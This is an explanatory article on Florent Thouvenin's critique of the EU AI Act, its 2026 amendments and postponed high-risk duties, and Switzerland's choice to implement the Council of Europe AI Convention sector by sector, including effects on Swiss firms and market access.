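# Florent Thouvenin on the EU AI Act and a Swiss alternative

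## What did Switzerland have to decide about the EU AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with the last main stage in August 2028. Switzerland is not an EU member and no treaty obliges it to adopt the Act, but copying EU rules can make trade easier. Swiss officials, companies and academics argued for several years over whether to copy the Act. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided not to. It chose to ratify the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and to adjust existing Swiss law to fit that treaty.

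Florent Thouvenin, who holds the chair of information and communications law at the University of Zurich, was among the academics who had argued against copying the Act. In 2024 he also chaired the steering committee of the university's Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law, where his co-author Stephanie Volz was managing director. His comparison of the two approaches dates from a position paper that the university's Digital Society Initiative published in November 2021, seven months after the European Commission presented its first draft of the Act. Thouvenin and Volz (2024) made the main statement of it in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz* ("A legal framework for the use of AI in Switzerland"), where they set out the case against copying the Act and a first list of amendments to Swiss law. White papers that the two published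 in June 2024 cover single topics, such as manipulation, in more detail. Most recently, in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, published in the online law journal Jusletter, Thouvenin (2026) took the government's decision as settled and worked out what it requires for transparency and data protection.

### What the Act contains

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that runs with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after it goes into operation. The system must also infer, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The inference requirement is mostly what separates AI systems from other software, so the definition covers a program that has learned from past job applications how to rank new ones, but not a payroll program that only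 carries out rules a person wrote. EU lawmakers rewrote the definition several times, and Thouvenin and Volz observe that the final version largely matches that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Council of Europe's treaty has a nearly identical definition, so little of the Swiss debate is about how to define AI.

They say the Act is in substance product safety law, because a maker has to meet certain requirements before selling. How strict the requirements are depends on the use. At the strictest level, Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, including social scoring, certain kinds of predictive policing, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also prohibits real-time biometric identification of people in public spaces, with exceptions.

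The bulk of the Act concerns high-risk AI systems. A system can fall into this class by being part of a regulated product. Article 6(1) covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product under the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if those laws require an outside body to check it. Medical devices and lifts are examples. Otherwise the intended use decides. Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, a list of sensitive fields that includes biometrics, education, employment, migration and access to essential services. Software that grades pupils, filters job applications or rates a borrower's creditworthiness belongs here. (The 2024 article cites Annex II for high-risk systems, which follows the numbering of an earlier draft. In the final text Annex II is a list of criminal offences.)

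Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank, the firm is the provider. It has to run a risk management process, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and make the system keep logs. It also has to design the tool so that a person can effectively oversee it and so that it is appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Before the sale, the tool must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. If the firm follows the EU's harmonised technical standards, the tool is presumed to meet them. The bank is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority, and has fewer duties, such as following the provider's instructions.

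Systems with limited risks are subject only to the transparency duties in Article 50. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as AI-generated. A separate chapter, starting at Article 51, covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have many uses. Their developers must document the models regardless of how they are eventually used, and have further duties if a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

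National market surveillance authorities and an AI Office inside the European Commission share enforcement. A company that sells or uses a prohibited system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of the high-risk or transparency rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure normally applies, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion faces a fine of up to €140 million for a prohibited practice. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €1.4 million for the same practice.

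### What applies in December 2026

Much of the Act now applies, but the high-risk duties, which Thouvenin and Volz call its core, do not. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. That law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a law that changes several others at once). The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026.

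The new high-risk dates in the table below come from the Council of the EU's press release on the adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*. The steps up to August 2025 come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the last row comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
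|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI ("AI literacy"), the original prohibitions | Softer wording on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; national authorities and penalties | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | Date unchanged for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Four months' grace |
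| December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance of AI components in the EU's own large IT systems (Annex X) | Date unchanged |

The high-risk rules will not apply to every system on the new dates. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling that type afterwards with no extra duties, until it significantly changes the design. The Commission had wanted a looser start date that depended on its own finding that technical standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council both insisted on fixed dates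 instead. Because of the delay, nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk chapter, so estimates of what it costs or prevents, whether from Thouvenin or his critics, are forecasts.

The Omnibus also changes some of the Act's substance. It takes machinery largely out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission will instead write the AI requirements for machines into secondary legislation under the EU's machinery regulation, and has until August 2028 to do so. For products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, a new procedure lets the Commission limit the Act where sector law already contains similar AI requirements. Both changes move slightly towards the sector-by-sector method that Thouvenin and Volz had recommended. Other changes move away from it. The Omnibus adds bans on sexual deepfakes and abuse material, which were not in the Commission's proposal, and gives the AI Office sole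 authority, with exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The AI omnibus is separate from a second digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed alongside it and which covers rules on data and cybersecurity, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The proposed changes to EU data protection law are part of the second omnibus. Swiss commentary tends to blur the two. *Überbordende Digitalregulierung* (2026), a late-August opinion piece in Netzwoche by two staff members of the business federation Economiesuisse, treats them as one package, of which little survived beyond the postponement of some AI duties. That is a fair complaint about the relief companies have had so far, but it understates the AI omnibus, which is law, by grouping it with proposals that were still in dispute.

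### Copying the Act or amending Swiss law

When the Swiss parliament writes EU rules into Swiss law without being obliged to, Swiss lawyers call it *autonomer Nachvollzug*, or autonomous adoption. For AI, Thouvenin and Volz saw this as one of two serious options in 2024. The other was to apply existing Swiss law, and to revise or supplement it where AI causes problems it does not cover.

Suppose the credit-scoring tool turns down applicants of a certain origin more often, for no good reason. Under a Swiss copy of the AI Act, the law would mainly impose duties on the software firm before the sale, covering data, documentation and testing. The second option starts from the harm, so the questions are whether the rejected applicant has a claim against the bank and whether the same claim would exist if a loan officer had made the decision. The applicant's claim is uncertain under current Swiss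 law, because the general ban on discrimination binds the state and only scattered rules bind private parties. Parliament would have to close that gap.

The authors held that Switzerland would need such amendments whether or not it copied the Act. In their view, a copy of the Act would not by itself compensate the applicant. The question was therefore whether Switzerland should also copy the Act. Swiss firms that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the Act either way, so the argument for copying it was mostly about easier access to the EU market.

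### How the government decided

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, set up a working group on AI in 2018. Thouvenin and Volz write that the group, which reported in December 2019, saw no immediate need to act. But according to the fuller account in *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), a report by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), the group thought general law sufficient in principle but found considerable need for clarification and action in certain fields of application. Federal officials were therefore already thinking along the lines of the second option in 2019. Guidelines for the federal administration's own use of AI followed in 2020.

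Pressure then grew as members of parliament filed a string of motions and questions asking for AI rules, civil society groups petitioned the government, and the EU's draft moved towards adoption. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a study of possible approaches by the end of 2024. These had to be compatible with both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention). The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024, and OFCOM credits Switzerland with a key role in developing it.

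The study appeared on 12 February 2025. Officials had looked at 20 countries and found that no approach clearly prevailed. Outside the EU, very few of them had binding law specifically for AI as of autumn 2024. For Switzerland the study laid out three approaches, each going further than the one before:

1. carry on amending law topic by topic and sector by sector, with no general AI regulation;
2. ratify the AI Convention, with either a minimal implementation that binds the state more than private parties, or a more extensive one that binds both to a similar degree;
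3. ratify the AI Convention and implement it in line with the AI Act.

The third option is roughly the autonomous adoption that Thouvenin and Volz had opposed. According to the study, it could ease access to the EU market but would mean a high level of regulation in Switzerland. Thouvenin and Volz's own preference falls somewhere between the first and second options. It matches neither exactly because their 2024 article mentions the AI Convention but does not base the choice on it.

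On the same day, the Federal Council chose something close to the second approach. It would ratify the AI Convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law, sector by sector where possible. Rules that cut across sectors would be limited to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Albert Rösti, the member of the Federal Council in charge of communications, signed the AI Convention on 27 March 2025. Signing did not change Swiss law, because the treaty's provisions take effect only once lawmakers write them into domestic statutes. In his 2026 article, Thouvenin writes that the Federal Council rightly ("zu Recht") rejected regulating AI as a technology, and he cites his own article with Volz. He still disagrees about the details, on which the AI Convention leaves each state a great deal of discretion.

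The government gave itself until the end of 2026 to complete two tasks. The justice department, with two other departments, was to draft the binding measures for consultation, when cantons, parties and associations comment on a bill before it goes to parliament. The second task, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was to draw up a plan for non-legislative measures, which had to consider how compatible the Swiss approach is with those of the country's main trading partners.

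Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* reports that the consultation has been delayed and is now due in spring 2027. The Federal Council took note of interim results on 28 October 2026. The government published two non-binding documents that month. One surveys current and planned AI measures across the federal offices, and the other is a toolkit for associations and companies that want to write voluntary codes of conduct. If the new date holds, Swiss parties and cantons will be commenting on the Swiss draft some months before any of the EU's high-risk duties apply.

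## What does Thouvenin think is wrong with the Act's design?

### Regulating a technology

Thouvenin and Volz's main objection is that the Act regulates AI as a technology. They want the law to address effects on people, whatever tool causes them. Suppose one employer sorts job applications with a points table, written by a personnel manager, that deducts points for foreign school certificates. Another employer uses software that has learned to do the same from past hiring decisions. The rejected applicants are equally badly off, but only the second employer's system counts as AI and falls under the high-risk rules.

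The EU considers the Act technology-neutral because it does not distinguish between kinds of AI. Thouvenin and Volz answer that lawyers normally call a rule technology-neutral if it applies in the same way whether or not anyone uses a technology, and whichever one they use. A ban on discrimination in hiring is neutral in this sense because it applies whether or not the employer uses AI, unlike a law on AI in hiring.

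The dispute is partly about a word, but the more important question is whether AI's risks differ enough from others to need their own rules. The European Union thinks they do, and its 2026 amendments list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks inherent to AI systems. Thouvenin and Volz partly agree. They write that a discriminatory system affects far more people than one prejudiced manager, that feedback loops can entrench the discrimination when a system's output becomes training data, and that it is often hard to find out which characteristic led to a decision. But they also think that statistical tests can prove discrimination by a system more easily than discrimination by a person, and that a system is easier to correct. These points don't show that a neutral rule would fail, but they do suggest that victims would need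 help with proof.

The authors also think the EU acted too early. Rules for a technology that is still changing quickly may miss the real problems, hold back development or have unintended effects. As evidence, they cite how often the EU had to rewrite its own text. The 2021 draft tied the definition of AI to a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods as well as machine learning, and the final version dropped the list. The draft also sorted most systems by intended use, which a general-purpose model does not have, so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers had to add a chapter for such models late in the process. Kaminski (2026), who explains the Act to American lawyers, notes that this chapter departs from the product safety framework used in the rest of the Act.

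Events since 2024 support part of this argument. The definition of an AI system has held up so far, as the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. But the list of prohibited practices needed updating, and lawmakers added bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material in response to technology that had spread after they passed the Act. Angela Müller, who led policy and advocacy at the civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch, had already pointed out in *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* (2022) that under the draft the Commission could add high-risk uses by itself, but updating the prohibitions would take a new law. A technology-neutral ban on making sexual images of people without their consent would probably not have needed the update.

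The postponement of the high-risk duties is weaker evidence for the authors' argument than it appears. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which could have happened with a mature technology too. The amendments also introduced separate codes for machine learning, generative AI and "emerging" kinds such as agents. These codes are in tension with the claim that the Act does not distinguish kinds of AI, but they only determine which outside bodies may assess which systems and do not change the duties.

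Thouvenin pushed the argument further at an Alpine Privacy Days workshop in March 2025. The source is a participant's notes, which the US law firm Fox Rothschild published as *Is the EU AI Act a Jenga piece*, so the wording may not be his, and several points are questions rather than positions. He asked whether it would have been better not to define AI systems at all. Without a definition, the high-risk duties would have to cover every hiring procedure, including the manager's points table, or none, and given his other writing, Thouvenin presumably prefers none. According to the notes, he also observed that the Act prohibits some practices only when someone uses AI for them, and asked why transparency rules should focus on AI when a person can alter a picture in Photoshop. He also asked whether the Act resembles the old "Red Flag" laws, which required someone to walk in front of a car to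 warn others.

### Product safety rules on top of sector rules

Product safety laws such as those for toys and medical devices each cover one kind of product. The AI Act is also product safety law, but it sets general requirements for very different products because they use the same technology. These requirements apply in addition to the sector rules, so the maker of an AI-based medical device has to satisfy both. Thouvenin and Volz see a risk that the two sets of rules will duplicate or contradict each other. They would instead have reviewed each sector law and amended it where AI made that necessary.

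The EU has since made a concession on duplication, though mainly one of form. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to its own sector law because makers of AI safety components for machines could otherwise have had to comply with both regimes, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. In the same amendments, the EU still maintains that the Act complements sector law without duplicating it. The amendments also require the AI rules for machines to offer protection consistent with the Act's, so a machine maker will face similar demands through one law instead of two.

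For other products, manufacturers can build the AI checks into the risk and quality management they already carry out. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to do this, so it is too early to say how much double work will remain. The duplication argument is weaker for software that filters CVs or grades pupils, because no dedicated product safety law covers it.

The evidence that the Act contradicts other laws is weaker. Thouvenin and Volz give an example from data protection. They read Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as prohibiting certain fully automated decisions about people, while the AI Act generally allows such decisions and attaches conditions to the high-risk ones. The two approaches do differ, but the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a company can comply with both by following the stricter rule.

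Other scholars have a different worry, that the product safety model may not suit fundamental rights at all. An inspector can test a lift by loading it, but whether a hiring tool treats people fairly depends on who uses it, where and on whom. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights law, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. Müller raised a practical version of this worry in 2022, that private companies dominate the bodies that write the harmonised technical standards and civil society groups find it hard to take part. Kaminski likewise describes hard law built around a "softer belly" of technical standards, and sees a threat to the Act's legitimacy.

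### A CV filter that follows the rules

Thouvenin and Volz's third objection is that the Act does not name the harms it is meant to prevent and gives victims no claim to damages. They write that a company can readily meet every requirement and still discriminate against people, manipulate them or harm them. They do not work through a case. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could happen with software that filters CVs, one of their examples of a high-risk system.

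A software firm trains a hiring filter on employers' past records, leaving out names and ethnic origin. The filter learns to mark people down for a long commute, because employees with long commutes tended to leave sooner. The firm manages its risks, checks its data, writes the documentation and lets recruiters overrule the ranking. In its tests, the filter shortlists 40% of majority applicants and 38% of minority applicants. The firm records the gap as an acceptable residual risk, which the Act permits. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this approach to risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

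An employer then buys the filter and follows the instructions. In its city, minority families live mostly in the outer districts. The filter shortlists 40% of majority applicants (400 of 1,000) but only 24% of minority applicants (48 of 200). At the majority rate, 80 minority applicants would have been shortlisted. If commuting distance doesn't affect how well people do these jobs or how long they stay, there is no good reason for the gap, and about 32 people have missed out because of where they live. Thouvenin and Volz call this proxy discrimination, because apparently neutral data stands in for a protected characteristic. The recruiter who checks the ranking sees individual applicants with long commutes and notices nothing wrong.

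Article 10 is the provision most likely to have caught the problem. It requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to prevent and correct them. The authors therefore go too far when they write that the Act does not name the harms. A strict authority might also decide that the firm should have tested the filter on data from more cities, and so did not meet every duty. How strict the authorities will be depends partly on standards that are not yet ready.

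But the duty in Article 10 falls on the software firm, and in this case the gap arose at the employer. The 2026 amendments recognise that deployers can cause bias too. They allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but expressly create no obligation to look for it. As Müller pointed out in 2022, better data also cannot remove unfairness that comes from the setting in which someone uses a system.

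Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Müller had asked for a duty of this kind, which was missing from the 2021 draft. The final version covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and the users of certain credit and insurance systems. A city government that bought the CV filter would have to do the assessment and might notice where its minority residents live, but an ordinary private employer would not have to do one.

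Article 86 also fills a gap that Müller had criticised in the draft, which gave no rights to the people affected. A rejected applicant can now ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains, this right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed only the first three sections of the high-risk chapter. In practice it may be of little use before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to give the employer the information needed for an explanation. Even with an explanation, an applicant who learns that the filter marked down a long commute still does not know that it rejected minority applicants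 more often.

The applicant has to seek compensation under other EU law. EU equality directives prohibit private employers from discriminating on grounds of ethnic origin, including indirectly. Once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. These rules apply equally to the manager's points table, so they are the kind of neutral rules that Thouvenin and Volz want. The GDPR allows people to claim damages if someone processed their data unlawfully. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, covers software, but only for harm such as injury, property damage and loss of data, not for discrimination alone. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

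The objection is therefore stronger against a Swiss copy of the Act than against the Act in the EU, where other laws already give the 32 applicants a claim. Swiss discrimination law has gaps, so a copied Act could leave the applicants with an explanation but no clear claim.

The Act still adds something, because it makes evidence easier to get. It requires the software firm to keep test records and documentation, and the amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce discrimination law obtain them through the market surveillance authority. According to the notes from the 2025 workshop, one could "arguably" get to the same result without the Act, because standards, general law and sector law would remain. That is right about the claim against the employer, which the applicants could still bring, but they would find it harder to discover that they had a case.

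### The EU's reasons for passing the Act

Thouvenin and Volz give several reasons why the EU chose a design they consider poor, and conclude that none of these reasons is relevant to Switzerland.

One has to do with the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and the Act rests mainly on its power over the internal market, with data protection as a second basis. Some member states were planning their own AI laws, which could have split that market. The authors add that regulating a technology gives the EU influence in fields where it otherwise couldn't legislate, such as education and law enforcement. The Swiss parliament doesn't need this indirect route in private law, because it can amend the civil code directly. The contrast is less clear for schools and the police, which are largely the responsibility of the cantons.

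Thouvenin and Volz also blame politics for the Act's design. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament in November 2019 that the EU had to master key technologies such as AI and set the framework for the world, as it had with data protection. They read this as a promise to regulate AI just as comprehensively, and say that passing a law before the Commission's term ended in July 2024 then became very important. They think this left no time or political room to ask whether the approach made sense. The speech is good evidence that the Commission was ambitious, but it is weaker evidence that the law was rushed, since the EU negotiated for over three years.

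The authors consider the Brussels effect probably the most important reason. The EU wanted a standard that other countries would have to follow. A company abroad has to follow the Act if it sells its system in the EU or if someone uses the system's output there. They argue that only rules for the technology itself could set such a global standard, and that a law dealing only with the effects of AI within the EU could not. This seems too strong, since EU competition law, which Müller mentions as a precedent for this kind of reach, applies to companies abroad because of how their conduct affects the EU market. Design requirements are probably more effective, though, since companies often find it easier to build one version for everyone. Müller expected Swiss users to get some of the Act's protection in this way, even if Switzerland did not copy the Act.

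The bigger weakness is that the list of motives omits the EU's stated aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. People in Switzerland have the same interest in those. Thouvenin and Volz can dismiss that aim only if the Act protects people badly, so their objection about motives depends on the one about harms.

### The case for a horizontal law

Defenders of a general law argue that piecemeal rules leave gaps. Ruschemeier and Bareis note that AI affects product safety, consumer protection, copyright and data protection, among other areas of law, and argue that rules for selected areas lack the scope and depth of a general act. For example, no product law covered hiring software, so parliament had none to amend. A general law also spares a company that sells the same system to banks, schools and employers from working out different requirements for each.

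They can also argue that preventing harm is better than compensating for it. A right to sue helps only people who notice that something went wrong, and a rejected applicant usually gets just a polite letter. Testing systems before they are sold can protect people who would never complain. The risk classes limit the cost, since most AI systems face few duties or none. The argument for prevention is the best reply to Thouvenin and Volz. Their point that compliant systems can still discriminate does not defeat it, because safety rules for cars do not prevent every accident either. Whether the duties are worthwhile depends on how many cases they prevent and at what cost, which is still unknown.

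Müller supported the draft but shared some of this reasoning. She welcomed its broad scope, and thought its transparency duties important because the public knows so little about who uses such systems and for what. But she wanted the scope to depend on a system's effects on people, not on the technique behind it. This is close to Thouvenin and Volz's main objection, though she raised it because she wanted stronger protection. She also doubted that lawmakers can assign risk classes in advance, because the risk depends on purpose and context. She proposed quickly checking each use for warning signs instead, with more extensive transparency duties the more signs the check found. She feared that listing a use as high-risk would legitimise it before the public had debated whether to allow it at all.

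Müller's views on Switzerland were similar to Thouvenin's. She wrote that the country did not have to copy the EU, and questioned whether one horizontal law could suit everything from factory conveyor belts to welfare benefits. Her discussion of the gaps in Swiss law relied on work that Thouvenin had co-written. Opinion at a Zurich conference in March 2026 was similar. *Regulating AI*, a report by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), lists among its main points that a single set of rules cannot cover the internal market, innovation, fundamental rights and discrimination at once.

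Müller wanted outright bans on some uses, such as biometric recognition in public spaces. Such a ban is hard to write without naming the technology, because a police officer recognising a face in a crowd differs from a camera network recognising every face. In the same journal issue, the Swiss law professor Rolf H. Weber proposed a technology-neutral framework law with amendments to existing statutes under it, which would fall between the two models.

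## What would Swiss firms gain or lose if Switzerland copied the Act?

### When a Swiss firm falls under the Act

The AI Act reaches Swiss firms in two main ways. Article 2(1)(a) covers any provider, wherever it is based, that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. This second rule can apply to firms that do not think of themselves as exporters. It covers a Swiss bank that builds a chatbot for its website if EU residents can use the chatbot, according to *Yet another European regulation with extraterritorial application?*, a commentary from CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking and financial law.

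The reach of the rule on output is unclear. A recital of the Act refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, so CDBF thinks that accidental use is not enough for the Act to apply. Its example is a US company that sells analyses of the American stock market. If a subscriber in the EU happens to use them to trade European shares, the company could argue that it falls outside the Act.

The definition of a provider is another difficulty because it requires the firm to have placed a system on the EU market. On a strict reading, a Swiss developer that never sells there is not a provider, even if its system's output ends up in the EU. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2024), in *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen*, notes that the legal literature raises this problem, but thinks EU lawmakers probably wanted the Act to apply broadly.

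Swiss providers of high-risk systems or general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before they enter the market. For a high-risk system, the representative makes sure the system is in the EU's database and gives the authorities documents on request. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it has to resign. The Federal Office of Justice sees a possible conflict with Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, which punishes people who perform official acts for a foreign state without permission. A representative who passes on information kept in Switzerland might be doing that.

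### Three firms

Exporters have to comply with the Act regardless of Swiss law. Thouvenin and Volz therefore argue that parliament can give Switzerland an advantage over the EU as a business location only by writing its own rules. Three invented firms that work with software for ranking job applicants show how far this is true. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the Act's main duties start on 2 December 2027.

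- A software company in Zurich sells its ranking tool to employers in Germany and Switzerland.
- A recruitment agency in St. Gallen runs a tool it has bought on its own computers. It sends the resulting shortlists to a hotel group in Austria and to Swiss clients.
- A software company in Bern sells its own tool only to Swiss employers, who use it to fill jobs in Switzerland.

| Firm | Position under the EU's Act | If Switzerland copies the Act | If Switzerland has its own rules |
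|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich software company | Provider for its German sales, with a representative in the EU | Same duties for its Swiss sales | Two sets of rules, but possibly lighter duties for Swiss sales |
| St. Gallen agency | Deployer for its Austrian work, no representative needed | Deployer duties for its Swiss work too | Swiss rules alone for its Swiss work |
| Bern software company | Outside the Act | Full provider duties for the first time | Swiss rules alone |

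Little would change for the Zurich company if Switzerland copied the Act. The company has to test and document the tool for German customers anyway, and would probably sell the same version at home. It might welcome a Swiss copy, because its competitor in Bern would then have the same costs.

The St. Gallen agency can separate its markets more easily because it provides a service and can handle Austrian and Swiss clients differently. The Act's recitals mention EU companies that contract work out to a firm abroad, so the agency could hardly argue that the Act doesn't cover its Austrian work. If it had built the tool itself, it would also face the uncertainty about who counts as a provider.

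Copying the Act would affect the Bern company most. CDBF concludes that the Act should not cover a Swiss employer who uses AI to screen applicants for a job in Switzerland, even if some apply from the EU, as long as the employer uses the results only in Switzerland. By the same reasoning, the Bern company stays outside the Act until a customer uses its tool to fill a post in Munich.

Thouvenin and Volz are therefore right about exporters, but the "location" advantage for Switzerland is narrower than it sounds. For companies that sell AI, the Act's duties depend mainly on the market they sell to. A German software company could also offer Swiss employers a lighter version of its tool, so separate Swiss rules would give the Bern company little advantage over it. Employers in Switzerland would benefit more, because those hiring at home do not have the deployer's duties that employers in the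 EU have. Start-ups could also find their first customers in Switzerland before they have to pay for compliance with the Act. Swiss job applicants would have less protection, since nobody would have to test the Bern company's tool for them unless Swiss law required it.

### Would copying make it easier to sell in the EU?

The main argument for copying the Act is that it could make trade easier through the MRA, the agreement under which Switzerland and the EU accept each other's conformity assessments. The MRA covers 20 product sectors and 73% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Federal Council's factsheet *Technische Handelshemmnisse (MRA)* (2025). The factsheet describes a medium-sized machine-tool maker that sells mostly to Italy and Germany. The firm needs only one assessment, which it can get in Switzerland. Unlike an American competitor, it also doesn't have to name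 an importer or representative in the EU and print their contact details on its labels.

The Act threatens this arrangement for products that contain AI. OFCOM counted 12 of the 20 sectors as affected, including medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery. As long as the MRA doesn't include the Act's requirements, a Swiss firm that makes lifts with a high-risk AI safety component will need a body in the EU to assess the AI part, on top of the assessment the lift already needs. The firm will also need a representative, and the packaging will have to show the importer's address. These requirements will start in August 2028, when the Act's duties for these products begin.

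A Swiss copy of the Act would not solve the problem by itself. The Federal Office of Justice says Switzerland would have to align its product rules with the Act, and both sides would then have to extend the MRA. Until they did, the EU would not recognise Swiss assessments of the AI part, however similar the two laws were. This has already happened with medical devices. Switzerland adopted rules in line with the EU's new regulation, but since May 2021 the EU has refused to update the MRA for them because of a wider dispute about how the Swiss–EU agreements should work. Swiss manufacturers therefore need an assessment from an EU body. In 2024, Thouvenin and Volz thought an extension to AI unlikely for the same political reasons, and dismissed easier access as a vague hope.

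Their assessment was reasonable at the time, but the politics have changed. On 2 March 2026 Switzerland and the EU signed a broad package of agreements that includes an update of the MRA, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). Under the new *Institutionelles Protokoll* (2026), the two sides must integrate EU laws within the MRA's field as quickly as possible. A joint committee does this by amending the annex that lists the relevant laws. If a change needs domestic approval, Switzerland has up to two years, or three if there is a referendum. The two sides normally apply the change provisionally in the meantime.

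The accompanying *Änderungsprotokoll* between Switzerland and the EU (2026) allows the committee to add new chapters, but only by consensus. The protocol also lets firms in Switzerland fulfil certain duties that the listed laws impose on firms in the EU. If the committee listed the AI Act, Swiss manufacturers might not need a representative in the EU.

Whether the AI Act falls within the MRA's field probably depends on the product. There is a good case that it does for lifts and toys, because the MRA already covers them and the AI check will be part of their existing assessment. The case is even better for machinery, since the Commission is now due to put the AI requirements into machinery law. The MRA has no chapter on hiring software, so the committee would have to agree on a new one. The Zurich company would gain little from that anyway. It has no second outside assessment to avoid, because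 Article 43(2) of the Act lets providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

The package therefore weakens Thouvenin and Volz's argument about AI in physical products, but hardly affects their argument about software such as the CV filter. It also gives Switzerland a reason to wait, because if the package comes into force, Switzerland can adopt the AI rules for lifts when the EU is ready to recognise its assessments, without copying the rest of the Act. Switzerland would then have to adopt those rules, though, so this would not be autonomous adoption. If it refused, lost before an arbitration tribunal and did not comply with the ruling, the EU could take proportionate countermeasures, even under another of the market agreements.

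None of this is in force yet. On 1 October 2026, the Council of States, the chamber of parliament that represents the cantons, approved all parts of the package except the electricity agreement (Manser 2026, *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse des EU-Pakets gut*). It also decided that the package should need a majority of both voters and cantons (Blunschi 2026, *Ständerat bleibt bei Bilateralen III auf Kurs*). In mid-November, a committee of the other chamber, the National Council, supported the same requirement for the part that updates the existing agreements (Meier 2026, *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III*).

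If a double majority is required, the package would need close to 58% of the popular vote, according to calculations that Kleinschmidt (2026) describes in *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III*. OFCOM gave 2028 as the earliest year the two sides could extend the MRA to AI. A Swiss lift maker planning for August 2028 would be unwise to count on that extension.

### Compliance, fines and large competitors

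Thouvenin and Volz write that complying with the Act takes a great deal of work and money, and that some of its requirements are unclear, but they give no figures. OFCOM could not quantify the effects either. It found no reliable data on the size of the Swiss AI market, and few companies answered its questionnaire about the Act, probably because they had no experience with it yet.

The costs would weigh more on small firms. Much of the work, such as writing the documentation and setting up a risk management process, takes a similar effort whether a company sells ten copies of its tool or ten thousand. If compliance cost €200,000 (an invented figure), a firm with a turnover of €2 million would spend 10% of its turnover on it, and a group with €2 billion only 0.01%. Thouvenin and Volz therefore expect the Act to strengthen large technology companies, which can afford to comply and can contest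 a fine or treat it as a cost of doing business.

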